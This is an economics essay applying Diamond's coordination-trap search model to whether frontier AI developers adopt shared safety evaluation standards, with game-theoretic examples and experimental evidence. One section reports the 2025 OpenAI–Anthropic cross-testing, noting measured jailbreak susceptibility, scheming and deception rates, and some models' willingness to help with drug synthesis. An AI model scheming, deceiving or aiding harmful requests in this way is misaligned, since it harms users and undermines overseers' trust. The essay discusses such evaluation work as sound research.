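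In a typical study of people leaving unemployment, the figures are about 0.7 for unemployed workers and 0.3 for vacancies. If firms post 10 percent more vacancies, hires rise by about 3 percent. This helps workers but makes each vacancy harder to fill. The second effect is a congestion externality, the harm each participant does to others by using up scarce partners or capacity. If workers and vacancies both increase by 10 percent, hires also rise by 10 percent and waiting times do not fall.

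This counts against Diamond's explanation in the labour market. Search there still has strategic complementarity, because workers gain more from searching when firms search more, and vice versa. But Petrongolo and Pissarides note that when additional search effort becomes increasingly costly, both a high and a low equilibrium are possible under increasing returns but not under constant returns.

Some studies do not find constant returns. For American manufacturing, Olivier Blanchard and Diamond got figures that add up to 1.38, and a study of Israel got 1.36. Another study got 0.61 for France and 0.26 for Spain. Petrongolo and Pissarides describe such departures as mild and rare. They are fairly rare, but 1.38 would be large enough to produce a trap. If carriers on the island with two kinds of tree met partners at the rate *e*^0.38, there would still be two stable active states, with about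 17 and 55 percent of people carrying nuts. The case against multiple equilibria in labour markets therefore rests on how many studies find constant returns.

Another result in the survey helps to explain where increasing returns come from. Suppose 100 unemployed workers each apply at random to one of 100 vacancies. Some vacancies get several applications and others get none, so only about 63 workers find jobs. With 200 workers and 200 vacancies, about 126 find jobs, so returns are constant. Now suppose the workers can't tell which jobs are vacant, and apply at random among 1,000 jobs, of which 900 are already filled. About 10 find work. If the numbers of unemployed workers and vacancies both double while the labour force stays the same, about 36 find work, nearly four times as many.

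Diamond's islanders are like the second group of workers, because they waste fewer meetings when more of them are carriers. A larger island with the same share of carriers would be no better off, so the increasing returns don't imply that big countries are richer than small ones. The increasing returns depend on people being unable to go straight to someone who wants to trade, so the mechanism is much weaker where traders can easily recognise or find each other.

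Labour-market estimates can't settle the matter for goods, houses or financial assets. Constant returns also don't rule out every effect of expectations. In *Endogenous business cycles with frictional labour markets*, Hashimzade and Ortigueira (2005) built a model with job search and investment in which optimism and pessimism drive business cycles without increasing returns. Many future paths in their model are consistent with the same starting point, which is enough to make the economy fluctuate but not enough to keep it stuck at low activity.

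### History and expectations

Diamond and Fudenberg found that when the same initial share of carriers can lead to either a busy path or a quiet one, both consistent with correct foresight, everyone is better off on the busy path, including the people who do the early climbing. This answers the Academy's worry about the burden of getting there, at least for islands where such a path exists.

These cycles also come from foresight. If islanders expect trade to pick up soon, they climb tall trees while carriers are still scarce, because they won't have to carry the nuts for long. Their climbing then produces the busy period they expected. Near the peak, they foresee that trade will slow down and become choosier about which trees to climb, so fewer new carriers replace those who trade. The cutoff, which is the tallest tree they will climb, therefore starts to rise or fall before the number of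 carriers does.

It would help to know when expectations can decide the outcome and when the starting point settles it. Paul Krugman, in *History versus Expectations* (1991), studied this in an economy where workers choose between two industries, one of which pays more as more people join it. Moving between them is costly, and it costs more when many people move at once. Let *r* be the discount rate, *β* the strength of the externality, and *γ* the speed at which workers move in response to a given gain. If

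*r*² > 4*βγ*,

history decides, and each starting point leads to only one outcome. If *r*² is smaller than 4*βγ*, there is a range of starting points from which the economy can go either way, depending on what people expect.

Impatient people don't care much about a crowd that will arrive later. If movement is slow, the crowd arrives too late to make moving first worthwhile, and if the externality is weak, its arrival doesn't help the first movers much. Krugman's formula doesn't carry over directly to Diamond's island, but the forces are similar. Optimism can restart activity on the shut-down island with one kind of tree because the number of carriers grows quickly and the islanders are patient, but it couldn't if they were impatient enough.

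*History and Coordination Failure*, a later paper on the same question, gives optimism a smaller role. It assumes that the benefits of other people's moving arrive after a delay, however short. If the cost of moving doesn't depend on how many others are moving, the starting point decides the outcome no matter how patient people are, because each person can do at least as well by letting others go first. In Krugman's model, workers have a reason to move early because moving costs more when many people move at once.

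In Diamond's model, an islander who walks past a tree can't come back to it later and must wait to find another, so islanders lose something by delaying even when nobody else is climbing. Optimism can therefore sustain activity somewhat more easily in the model than in a situation where the same opportunity stays open. If people can put off joining without losing anything, and would benefit only after others have joined, a shared belief that everyone will join soon is a poor reason to join now.

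### Luck and learning

Diamond's equations treat the population as infinite, so good and bad luck average out. On a small island, a few lucky meetings can noticeably change the number of people carrying nuts. In *A New Look at the Diamond Search Model*, Aoki (2001) rebuilt the model with a finite number of people and showed that chance can move the economy from the range of starting points that lead to one equilibrium into the range that leads to another. Such an economy can rise and fall without the foresight that Diamond and Fudenberg's cycles require.

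Chance doesn't necessarily favour the better equilibrium. Suppose an island has 100 people and the two kinds of tree, and people respond to the number of carriers they currently see. In the low state, the share of carriers typically varies by about 0.04 around 0.27, so it almost never reaches the barrier at 0.55. In the high state, it typically varies by about 0.05 around 0.618, which is only 0.07 above the barrier. It will probably fall below the barrier within a few units of time, then sink to 0.27 and stay there. With 10,000 people, the typical variation shrinks to about half a percentage point or less, and both states last. With ten people, chance can move the island out of either state fairly easily.

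The size of the population matters less in Banisch and Olbrich's simulations of learning islanders. After each step, people revise their estimate of the value of the position they have just been in, with or without nuts:

new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (reward + discounted value of the new position − old estimate).

The reward is positive for the pleasure of eating and negative for the effort of a climb. The learning rate *α* was usually 0.05. At that rate, if someone valued having nuts at 0.40 and having none at zero, then trading and eating a bunch worth 0.6 would raise their estimate for having nuts to 0.41.

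Banisch and Olbrich first fixed the chance of finding a partner, to test whether people would learn the cutoff that Diamond's formula gives. Patient people did, and impatient people came fairly close. They then let the chance of a trade depend on how many people had nuts. Starting from a busy island, every run settled at the higher active equilibrium until the discount rate was so high that hardly any trade was worth waiting for. Activity collapsed at a slightly lower discount rate than the equations predict, and sooner when people learned faster. When people put a lot of weight on recent experience, a bad spell is more likely to push their cutoff below the easiest tree, so that they stop climbing.

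In a more demanding test, Banisch and Olbrich started the island at the lower active equilibrium, where about 10 percent of people carried nuts and the cutoff was 0.303, just above the effort of 0.3 needed to climb the easiest tree. This equilibrium was unstable, a critical mass. The island moved away from it towards the busy state, but some runs stalled partway. Banisch and Olbrich suspected that people weren't trying enough different trees. When they added a random error of at most 0.0015 to each cutoff, the island reached the busy state. Islands of every size they tried did so after about the same number of decisions per person.

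Such a small amount of experimenting was enough because costs were spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.5, so there was always a slightly taller tree to try. On the island with two kinds of tree, an experiment that small would never lead anyone in the low state to climb a tall one. Learning works well against pessimism when people can find out in small steps that they are wrong.

Banisch and Olbrich also simulated islands where each person had a different, fixed cutoff. The people most willing to climb were also the most likely to be carrying nuts already, and therefore unable to climb, so an equation that uses the average cutoff predicts too much production. They could correct for this by estimating the correlation between willingness to climb and carrying nuts.

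### An admired model with few direct successors

Diamond wanted to give a firmer foundation to John Maynard Keynes's idea that an economy can get stuck because demand is too low. Many Keynesian economists blamed slumps on wages that failed to fall. According to Danthine and De Vroey, Diamond left the labour market out of his model to show that an economy could get stuck even without this problem. He also saw the model as a rival to the work of Robert Lucas, whose explanation of business cycles gave governments much less reason to intervene.

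Economists praised the model, but few built on it as an account of recessions. "What I had hoped would happen, didn't happen," Diamond told Danthine and De Vroey. One reason was that Lucas's programme had a ten-year start. Critics could also treat Diamond's model as a special case of the standard one, with increasing returns added. Its policy advice was incomplete too, because Diamond recommended stimulating demand but included no government or other body that could do it. His later work with Fudenberg was supposed to turn the model into a theory of business cycles, but it mostly gave examples of what could happen.

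Danthine and De Vroey think the decisive change came from Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who, starting in 1982, turned Lucas's approach into models that economists could fill with realistic numbers and compare with data. A model with one equilibrium gives a definite prediction to compare with data, but Howitt objected that Diamond's model didn't explain which equilibrium the economy would reach.

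Labour economists mostly adopted the search model that Diamond developed alongside Dale Mortensen and Christopher Pissarides, with whom he shared the 2010 Nobel prize. That model normally has constant returns and a single equilibrium. Diamond's island model had more influence in research on money, housing and financial markets, where the main thing economists want to explain is often the time it takes to find a buyer. They could use his account of search without showing that the whole market was stuck at a low level of activity.

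## What would play the part of trade among AI developers

Diamond's islanders get stuck because a picked nut is worth nothing until someone else has picked one too. AI developers would be stuck in the same way only if adopting a shared evaluation standard produced something that became more valuable to each developer as more of the others produced it.

No published work appears to apply Diamond's model to AI safety standards, so the mapping below is original and untested. The closest work is Kapelko's *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), which models pairs of AI labs that could gain by sharing computing power and data but find deals too costly to arrange. A matchmaker arranges the deals for a fee and spends the money on alignment research. The labs trade resources, not safety results, and Kapelko doesn't cite Diamond.

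Other papers use the language of coordination failure without Diamond's model. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) applies it to labs deciding whether to accept stricter research rules. A lab that accepts them alone takes on disclosure, documentation and hostile replication of its results, and gains nothing while its competitors hold out. This describes a lone adopter fairly, but it fits the prisoner's dilemma as well as the stag hunt. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) is further from Diamond's model because its AI developers choose between restraint and racing ahead.

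### The island, term by term

| On the island | Among AI developers | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Trader | Frontier developer | Poorly: there are few developers, and they know each other |
| Tree | Model that is ready for testing | Well |
| Cost of climbing, *c* | Running the tests, giving access, writing the report, delaying the release | Well |
| Taboo on eating one's own nuts | Outsiders' distrust of results that a developer produces about itself | Partly: a developer also learns from its own tests |
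| Unsold coconut | Finished report that nobody can yet compare with anything or rely on | Fairly well, though a report can contain bad news |
| Partner | Rival with comparable results, or one willing to swap tests | Well for swaps, loosely otherwise |
| Arrival rate, *b*(*e*) | How soon a report becomes useful | Poorly |
| Impatience, *r* | Discounting, plus the speed at which new models make reports obsolete | Well, once obsolescence is included |

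The effort of climbing translates most easily, as the effort of testing a model. Some models take less work to test than others, and testing is easier for a developer that already has a large testing team. The taboo on eating nuts one has picked oneself is also a reasonable fit, since a developer gets limited credit for passing its own evaluation. But the developer can still use what it learns to fix the model, whereas an islander with no trading partners gets nothing from a nut. A complete halt to testing among developers is therefore harder to explain than a complete halt to climbing on the island.

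The arrival rate is the weakest part of the mapping. Diamond's carriers meet at random, whereas frontier developers can call each other. Kapelko similarly argues that when there are only a few AI labs, finding a partner is easier than working out what to exchange, agreeing on legal terms and checking that the other side complies.

If developers don't have to search, *b* need not rise with *e*, and in Diamond's original model that would rule out the trap. A trap can come back by another route. Suppose that *b* is fixed but the value of a trade, *y*, rises with the share of developers who have adopted. Differentiating Diamond's cutoff equation then gives

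d*c*∗/d*e* = *b* *y*′(*e*) / [*r* + *b* + *aG*(*c*∗)].

This is positive whenever *y*′(*e*) is, so developers would still accept higher costs when more of the others had adopted the standards. The comparison with Diamond therefore depends on whether a safety report becomes more valuable as rivals produce their own.

A developer can also compare one report with five rivals' reports at the same time and keep using it until the model is out of date, whereas trading uses up a coconut. If a report brings benefits at a rate of *v* per year and becomes obsolete at rate *δ*, it is worth *v*/(*r* + *δ*) today, where *r* is the developer's annual discount rate. If a new model replaces the old one every three months on average, so *δ* = 4, and the discount rate is 10 percent, the report is worth *v*/4.1. Doubling the discount rate hardly changes this, but if models lasted twice as long, the report would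 be worth almost twice as much. Three months is a plausible assumption. In July 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI had all released new models within the previous month.

Without the search, a shared standard looks more like a telephone than a coconut. Economists call telephones network goods, because they are more useful the more people have them. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro gave the standard analysis of such goods in "Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility" in 1985. In their model, a consumer will pay a basic amount for a product, plus an amount that depends on how many people they expect to use it or something compatible with it. Because consumers form these expectations before they buy, the same market can have several equilibria.

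Katz and Shapiro also found that firms with small networks or weak reputations tend to favour making their products compatible, while firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose it, even when it would benefit society. If safety standards work similarly, a developer whose own testing framework is already well regarded may have little interest in replacing it with a common one, and a lesser-known developer would gain more from the change. Six frontier developers are therefore unlikely to have the same payoffs, though it is simplest to start by assuming that they do.

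### Comparing results

Suppose a developer reports that attackers got past its model's safeguards in 4 percent of attempts. Without other figures, a customer can't tell whether that is good or bad. If five rivals ran the same attacks under the same conditions, the customer could rank all six models. With two adopters, customers can compare only one pair of models, but with six they can compare fifteen pairs, and each adopter's model is in five of them.

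More comparisons don't help every adopter, since someone has to come last. A developer that expects a poor score may prefer that nobody can compare its model with others. But adoption by others can make abstaining more damaging. If only one developer out of six reports its results, customers learn very little from the silence of the other five, but if five report, customers will probably suspect the sixth of hiding something. This pressure is a form of strategic complementarity, as a direct benefit to adopters would be.

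Some comparisons between models don't require their developers to adopt a shared standard. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool from Anthropic that generates scenarios and measures how often and how severely a model shows a chosen behaviour. The paper reports results for four behaviours on 16 models. Anyone who can send questions to a public model can run tests of this kind.

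Comparisons depend on developers adopting a shared standard when outsiders can't run the tests themselves, such as tests of unreleased models, tests with safeguards switched off, and checks on a company's internal systems. These comparisons may well be the most important, but there seems to be no estimate of how much more a customer or government values one developer's result when a rival has reported one too.

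### Sharing the cost of evaluators

Experts need a long time to build a good test of whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Running the test on another model is much cheaper. Let *F* be the cost of building a test and *m* the cost of running it once. If *n* developers share the test and split *F* equally, each pays *F*/*n* + *m*. With *F* = 6 and *m* = 1, a developer pays 7 alone, 4 if two share the test, 3 if three share it, and 2 if six share it.

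The saving rises with every adopter, but the second adds far more than the sixth, which saves each of the others only another 0.2. A steady group of clients would also let evaluators hire full-time specialists in biology or cybersecurity, which should make the tests better and cheaper.

These savings depend on the developers wanting the same test. If each of the six asks for its own version, the evaluator has to build six, and each developer pays 7 again. The White House accord on external auditors should bring evaluators more work and perhaps draw more specialists into the field, but it doesn't by itself spread the cost of building a common test.

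The United Kingdom has unusually detailed figures on AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems and providing evidence that they are trustworthy. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) puts the market at over 524 firms, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Whittaker's *AI assurance*, a law firm's summary of the government's research, reports 84 specialised firms, up from 17 in an earlier count. BCS's *What is AI assurance* attributes about £360 million of the total to these specialists. That averages roughly £4.3 million per specialised firm and £1.5 million for each of the rest.

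We would expect the number of specialists to rise if a bigger market let evaluators specialise, but it would also rise if demand grew and nothing became cheaper or better. The rise is therefore weak evidence for the kind of saving in the example. The figures cover assurance for AI systems in general, and independent third parties make up a relatively small part of that market, so it is uncertain what the figures imply about six frontier developers.

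The UK government also commissioned a study of what was holding the market back. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* concludes that supply and demand are both below their potential. It lists four main barriers: coordination failure, positive externalities, uncertainty about the AI market, and differences in what buyers and sellers know. Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, also report limits on both sides of the market.

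This is consistent with a Diamond-style explanation, in which clients wait for evaluators and evaluators wait for clients, but the study doesn't measure how much of the shortfall comes from coordination failure, because Frontier Economics identified the barriers from economic theory and the characteristics of the market. Frontier Economics also projects that the market could grow more than sixfold, to £6.53 billion by 2035, if it continues at about its recent growth rate, even if many of the barriers remain. The market is therefore probably young rather than stuck in a low state like Diamond's.

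### Getting others to rely on the result

Safety results in a shared format could save buyers, insurers and regulators a lot of work. Suppose a hospital comparing AI products would need 10 hours to learn to read reports in that format, and each report would then save it 4 hours of checking. If only two developers had adopted the format, the hospital would save 8 hours of checking, so learning the format wouldn't save time overall. A third adopter would raise the saving to 12 hours, which would give the hospital a reason to learn it. The hospital could then recognize all three developers' reports, so the third adoption would also benefit the first two.

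This benefit behaves more like a critical mass than the cost savings of a shared test do, since those savings are largest at the beginning. But that is true only if buyers wait until enough developers have adopted the standard. If a government required the standard from the start for AI systems sold to its departments, even a lone adopter would get the benefit. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes using regulation, technical standards and procurement in roughly this way for its research rules.

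Insurers face a harder problem, because they need to know how test results relate to actual losses. Six developers would give them very little data, even if all six used the same tests. An insurer might learn more from the thousands of businesses that use the models. Armilla's *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* argues that insurance can improve behaviour only as far as insurers can measure and price the risk. Armilla sells AI insurance, so it has an interest in better measurement, but the argument seems right.

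Most of the evidence on recognition is argument about what should happen. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thinks assurance could give companies a competitive advantage by earning customers' trust and convincing investors that expensive failures are less likely, according to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*. That would give companies a reason to get some kind of assurance, but they would have a reason to adopt the same standard as their rivals only if customers and investors find results from a shared standard easier to trust.

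At present there isn't much certification to recognise. Technical standards for AI are still developing, and the UK roadmap notes that none of the existing certificates for AI assurance skills comes from an organisation accredited by the national accreditation service. Formal certification could also be too slow for frontier models. The roadmap cites a 2021 survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. The survey found that approval took six months to a year on average, and that many firms opted out because of the cost. A frontier developer that had to wait that long might release its next model before the certificate arrived.

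### Testing each other's models

The closest equivalent to trade in Diamond's model is two developers testing each other's AI models. Each supplies a model and a set of tests, and receives results from tests it didn't design. Unlike publishing comparable scores, this requires a willing partner.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) described the exercise as the first of its kind.

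Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, in simulated scenarios covering misuse, sabotage, self-preservation and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). No model seemed seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). The o3 model was the most robust, while the other three were more willing to help with harmful requests, such as questions about how to synthesise drugs.

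OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in four areas.

| Area | What the tests looked for | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Whether a model puts system instructions ahead of a user's conflicting requests | Claude did very well, slightly better than o3 on direct conflicts |
| Jailbreaking | Whether attackers can get around the safeguards a model has learned in training | Claude did worse than o3 and o4-mini |
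| Hallucination | Whether a model invents facts | Claude refused up to 70 percent of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused less but invented more |
| Scheming | Whether a model deceives people or pursues hidden aims | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates; Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on than off |

OpenAI benefited from the exchange because Anthropic had tested for some behaviours, including whistleblowing, that OpenAI had paid less attention to. But Anthropic's findings mostly matched problems OpenAI was already working on, so they were more useful as confirmation than as a warning. They also came too late to affect a release, since the models were already public.

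The results were also hard to compare. OpenAI said it wasn't aiming for exact comparisons, because each company had more access to its own models and knew them better. It suggested that more standardisation and better shared testing software would make another round easier. If so, a shared standard would reduce the work needed for every future swap.

Having a willing partner may have been less important to OpenAI than it appears. OpenAI ran all its tests of Claude through a public API, so it needed Anthropic's cooperation mainly to relax the safeguards. That cooperation could also end at any time. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic revoked the special access soon after the tests, following a dispute over terms of use. The dispute wasn't necessarily about the tests.

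Musk proposed a much larger version in July 2026. He suggested that leading developers hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and give each other a week or two of early access to new models. The government would step in only if a company failed to deal with a problem that a rival had found. This would go beyond the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that xAI hasn't joined. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI use it to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, but Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that they don't share unreleased models.

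Musk returned to the idea on 14 September at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, where he said he wanted xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies to take part (Abdullahi, *Elon Musk’s AI Safety Plan*, 2026). Each company has its own test harness, a set of tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons or deliberate deception. Musk proposed "everyone applying everyone else's test harness" before a model's release (The News International, *Elon Musk’s bold AI safety idea*, 2026). A company that thought a rival's model was unsafe could say so publicly, and he expected a rival that ignored the warning to face enormous legal liability.

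The pooled tests would form a shared evaluation standard if the companies also agreed on access and reporting. Every model would undergo the same tests, even though no committee had chosen them. With six companies, a full round would require 30 reviews, five by each company.

The plan is voluntary, and some observers think the companies compete too fiercely for it to work, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). The article also quotes a White House official who said that the top companies "haven't agreed on anything". Including China would make agreement harder still. *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts thought a sweeping AI deal was unlikely at the coming meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

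Musk's plan would bring each company more reviewers, but each additional one would probably add less than the one before. Suppose a model has a hidden flaw, and each rival's tests have an independent 30 percent chance of finding it. With *k* rivals testing, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.7*ᵏ*. That is 51 percent with two rivals and 83 percent with five, and the fifth adds only about 7 percentage points. If the companies' tests resemble each other, the later ones add even less.

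A pair of developers can get a large part of the benefit of reciprocal testing without waiting for the rest of the industry, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. This counts somewhat against a trap. If pairs still rarely swap tests, it is more likely because they think the drawbacks, including what a competitor might learn or say about their model, outweigh the benefits.

### An example with six developers

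Suppose six identical developers are deciding whether to adopt a shared standard. Adopting costs a developer 0.8 and brings it a benefit of 0.3 for each other developer that adopts, through all the channels combined. A developer that abstains gets zero. The numbers are invented, since nobody has estimated the real ones.

| Number of others adopting | Benefit of adopting | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
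| 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | +0.1 |
| 4 | 1.2 | +0.4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | +0.7 |

A developer gains from adopting once three others have adopted. A developer that adopts alone loses 0.8, and one that leaves when everybody has adopted loses 0.7, so universal abstention and universal adoption are both equilibria. Universal abstention is a coordination trap because every developer prefers universal adoption.

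There is no equilibrium in between. If three developers have adopted, each of them has only two fellow adopters and loses 0.2, so it would rather drop out. Each of the three outsiders sees three adopters and would rather join. Once four have adopted, they all want to stay, and the other two want to join.

A developer that doesn't know what the other five will do should adopt if it expects more than about 2.7 of them to adopt on average. If it thinks all five are equally likely to adopt, each one's probability of adopting has to be above 53 percent.

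The example also contains something like Diamond's thick-market externality. When two developers have adopted, a third that joins loses 0.2 but gives each of the other two an extra 0.3. The three together gain 0.4, but the third has no reason of its own to join.

The trap exists only when the net cost of adoption is between 0 and 1.5. The 0.8 is the cost after subtracting whatever a developer gains from adopting alone, such as finding bugs in its own model. If those private gains covered the whole cost, even the first developer would adopt, and there would be no trap. If the net cost were above 1.5, it would exceed the benefit to each developer even when everyone else had adopted, so low adoption wouldn't be a trap.

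How the benefit grows also matters. Suppose it still reaches 1.5 with five other adopters, but they add 0.6, 0.4, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1 in turn, roughly as one would expect from sharing the cost of a test or swapping tests with more partners. Two other adopters would then be enough to make adoption worthwhile. If the same amounts came in the opposite order, perhaps because buyers took no notice until most developers had adopted, four would be needed. A standard that relies on recognition by buyers therefore needs more developers to start with than one that relies on shared costs.

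Reviewing rivals' models takes work too. If each other adopter brought a developer 0.3 in benefits but required 0.05 in reviewing work, the developer would need four other adopters instead of three for adoption to be worthwhile.

The most doubtful assumption is that a developer gets nothing by abstaining. Suppose that each adopter gives every abstainer a benefit of 0.2, for example by making the public more confident in AI. Adopting would then bring a developer only 0.1 more than abstaining for each other adopter. Even if all five others adopted, the gain would be 0.5, which is less than the cost of 0.8. Each developer would do better to free-ride, benefiting from others' effort without contributing, so universal abstention would be the only equilibrium.

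If abstainers do get nothing, however, the developers can escape without all six agreeing. Any four that started together would each gain at least 0.1, even if the other two never joined.

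## Whether a trap can hold among a few developers who can talk

On Diamond's island with only tall trees, a population of 10,000 needs 2,000 carriers before climbing is worth the effort, and one more carrier makes almost no difference. In the six-developer example, four adopters are enough, and each one makes a large difference to the others. Four companies that know each other could agree to adopt in a phone call, and the other two would follow.

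No two of the six could stop it either, because any four are enough. But in a deal among exactly four, if one member backs out, the other three each lose 0.2. Let *q* be the chance that each of the other members keeps its promise, and suppose that companies outside the deal don't adopt the standard. In a deal of size *k*, a member gains by keeping its promise if the expected benefit, 0.3(*k* − 1)*q*, is greater than the cost of 0.8.

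| Companies in the deal | Gain to each if all keep their promises | Confidence needed in each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 89% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 6 | 0.7 | 53% |

A wider deal needs less trust, though more companies have to agree to it.

### Moving one at a time

Developers also don't have to decide at the same time. Farrell and Saloner (1985) showed in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* that an industry won't get stuck with an old standard when a better one is available if firms have the same preferences, know this about each other, and decide in turn.

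The argument works backwards from the last of the six developers to decide. The sixth will adopt if three others already have. The fifth can adopt when only two have, because it knows that the sixth will follow and make four. By the same reasoning, the fourth needs only one earlier adopter, and the third needs none. So even if the first two developers abstain, the last four will adopt. The first two can work this out, and since each gets 0.7 when everybody adopts and nothing by abstaining, they adopt too.

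This strong result depends on each developer being sure of what the later ones want. If the first two have abstained and one of the last three privately dislikes the standard, the third developer is worse off for adopting. Farrell and Saloner found that such uncertainty can bring back the delay, which they call excess inertia.

In the two-developer stag hunt, for example, A gets 4 if it goes first and B follows, 0 if it goes first and B turns out to dislike the standard, and 2 if both stay put. Going first is therefore better for A only if it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to follow. If each thinks the other is 40 percent likely to follow, both wait, even if each would have followed the other.

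Two developers that both favour the standard can end this kind of delay by telling each other so. But Farrell and Saloner also found that talking can increase inertia when firms disagree. A developer that favours the standard might have adopted it first, hoping a reluctant rival would follow. After hearing the rival's objections, it has less reason to expect that, so it may not adopt at all.

A developer can also lose by going first even when everyone is sure to follow. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner 1986) considers firms or customers who already use an old standard and can only move to a new one gradually, so the early adopters suffer most of the losses from incompatibility. Suppose the six-developer payoffs are annual and one developer joins each quarter. The first to join still has a net loss after a year and a half, and reaches a net gain only in the seventh quarter.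 The fourth to join never loses anything, so everyone would rather be fourth. If the tests need replacing after a year, the first adopter never makes up its losses.

### Which outcome to expect without talks

When developers decide at the same time and can't be sure what the others will do, there is a fairly good argument for expecting the worse outcome. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten said that one equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player gets more from it, and risk-dominates it if it is the safer choice for players who don't know which of the two to expect.

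With two identical players and two choices, the risk-dominant choice is the one with the higher average payoff when the other player is equally likely to do either. In the stag hunt, adopting then gives an average of 2 and abstaining gives 2.5, so joint abstention is risk-dominant, even though joint adoption is payoff-dominant. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, but "Global Games and Equilibrium Selection" (1993), by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme, gives a reason to put risk dominance first.

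In a global game, players are slightly unsure of the payoffs, and each has private information about them. Suppose the six developers don't know what adoption costs, and each has its own estimate with a small error. Any developer whose estimate is below zero will adopt regardless of what the others do. A developer whose estimate is exactly zero thinks each rival's estimate is as likely to be below its own as above. It therefore expects about 2.5 of the other five to adopt, which would bring it a benefit of 0.75. So it adopts, as do developers with slightly higher estimates, and their adoption makes it worthwhile for developers with somewhat higher estimates to adopt too.

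The same reasoning works downwards from 1.5, the cost above which nobody adopts, and the two chains of reasoning meet at 0.75. Developers adopt only if they think the cost is below 0.75. At a cost of 0.8, all six now abstain, whereas two equilibria were possible without the small errors.

Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin extended this kind of reasoning to large groups in a 1998 paper on currency crises, where many speculators each decide whether to attack a currency. This reasoning helps answer Howitt's question of which equilibrium will occur. It also implies that a small change could have a large effect, since cutting the cost from 0.8 to 0.7 would raise the predicted number of adopters from zero to six.

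The theory predicts a single outcome only if developers' private information is precise compared with the information they share. If developers pool their cost estimates at a meeting, or a government institute publishes one, both equilibria can return. So the theory is probably a better guide to what developers do before they talk than to what they do afterwards.

### What people do in experiments

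John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published the best-known experiments on this problem in 1990. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes them in detail. Students chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to each other. Each got 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7, and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned 10 cents.

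In groups of 14 to 16, students' first choices varied widely, but 72 percent were choosing the lowest effort within ten rounds. The experimenters then made effort free, and 96 percent chose the highest effort by the fifth round, so the students evidently understood the game. When effort became costly again, 84 percent fell to the lowest level within five rounds.

The experimenters then put some of the same students into pairs, with the same payoffs. When partners stayed together, 90 percent of the students reached the highest effort within seven rounds, even though their large groups had just collapsed. When partners changed every round, effort varied with no clear trend. Frontier developers are more like the fixed pairs than the changing ones, which better resemble Diamond's islanders, who trade with a stranger and move on.

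A group of six falls between groups of two and fifteen, and judging by the payoffs, group size seems to matter a great deal. A student choosing between 7 and 1 earns 60 cents more by choosing 7 if everyone else does, and 60 cents less if anyone chooses 1. So 7 is the better choice only if there is at least an even chance that all the others will choose it. With one partner, the student must be at least 50 percent confident in that person. With five others, the student must be at least 87 percent confident in each, and with fourteen, 95 percent.

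A shared standard is usually less fragile than this, because one abstainer doesn't ruin it for the rest. Van Huyck and his colleagues also ran games in which pay depended on the middle choice in a group, usually of nine people, instead of the lowest. Nearly all the groups settled at the middle choice from the first round, so they neither collapsed nor improved. Developers that begin with separate testing practices could get stuck in the same way, even if none of them acted badly.

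None of these students could talk to each other. *Communication In Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1989; final version 1992) let pairs of players exchange nonbinding messages before choosing. In a game where one choice was safer and the other was better for both, messages from both players always led to the better equilibrium. A message from only one player did not always do so, perhaps because the sender still did not know what the other would do. In another game that also offered a cooperative strategy, one-way messages helped, but two-way messages did not always reduce coordination failures.

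This suggests that one developer announcing it will adopt a standard would do little to get others to join, and that a joint declaration should work better. But the experiments involved pairs, and a declaration by six companies leaves more room for doubt about whether all of them will follow through.

Incentives can also get a group out of a trap. Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, put students into fixed groups of four, each representing the employees of a firm. Each student chose how many hours to work hard, from 0 to 40, and got a bonus that depended on the lowest choice in the group. The bonus was low for the first ten rounds, and 45 of the 58 groups ended up with a lowest effort of zero. At that bonus, a student could expect to gain from working harder only if they were at least 94 percent confident that each of the other three would do the same.

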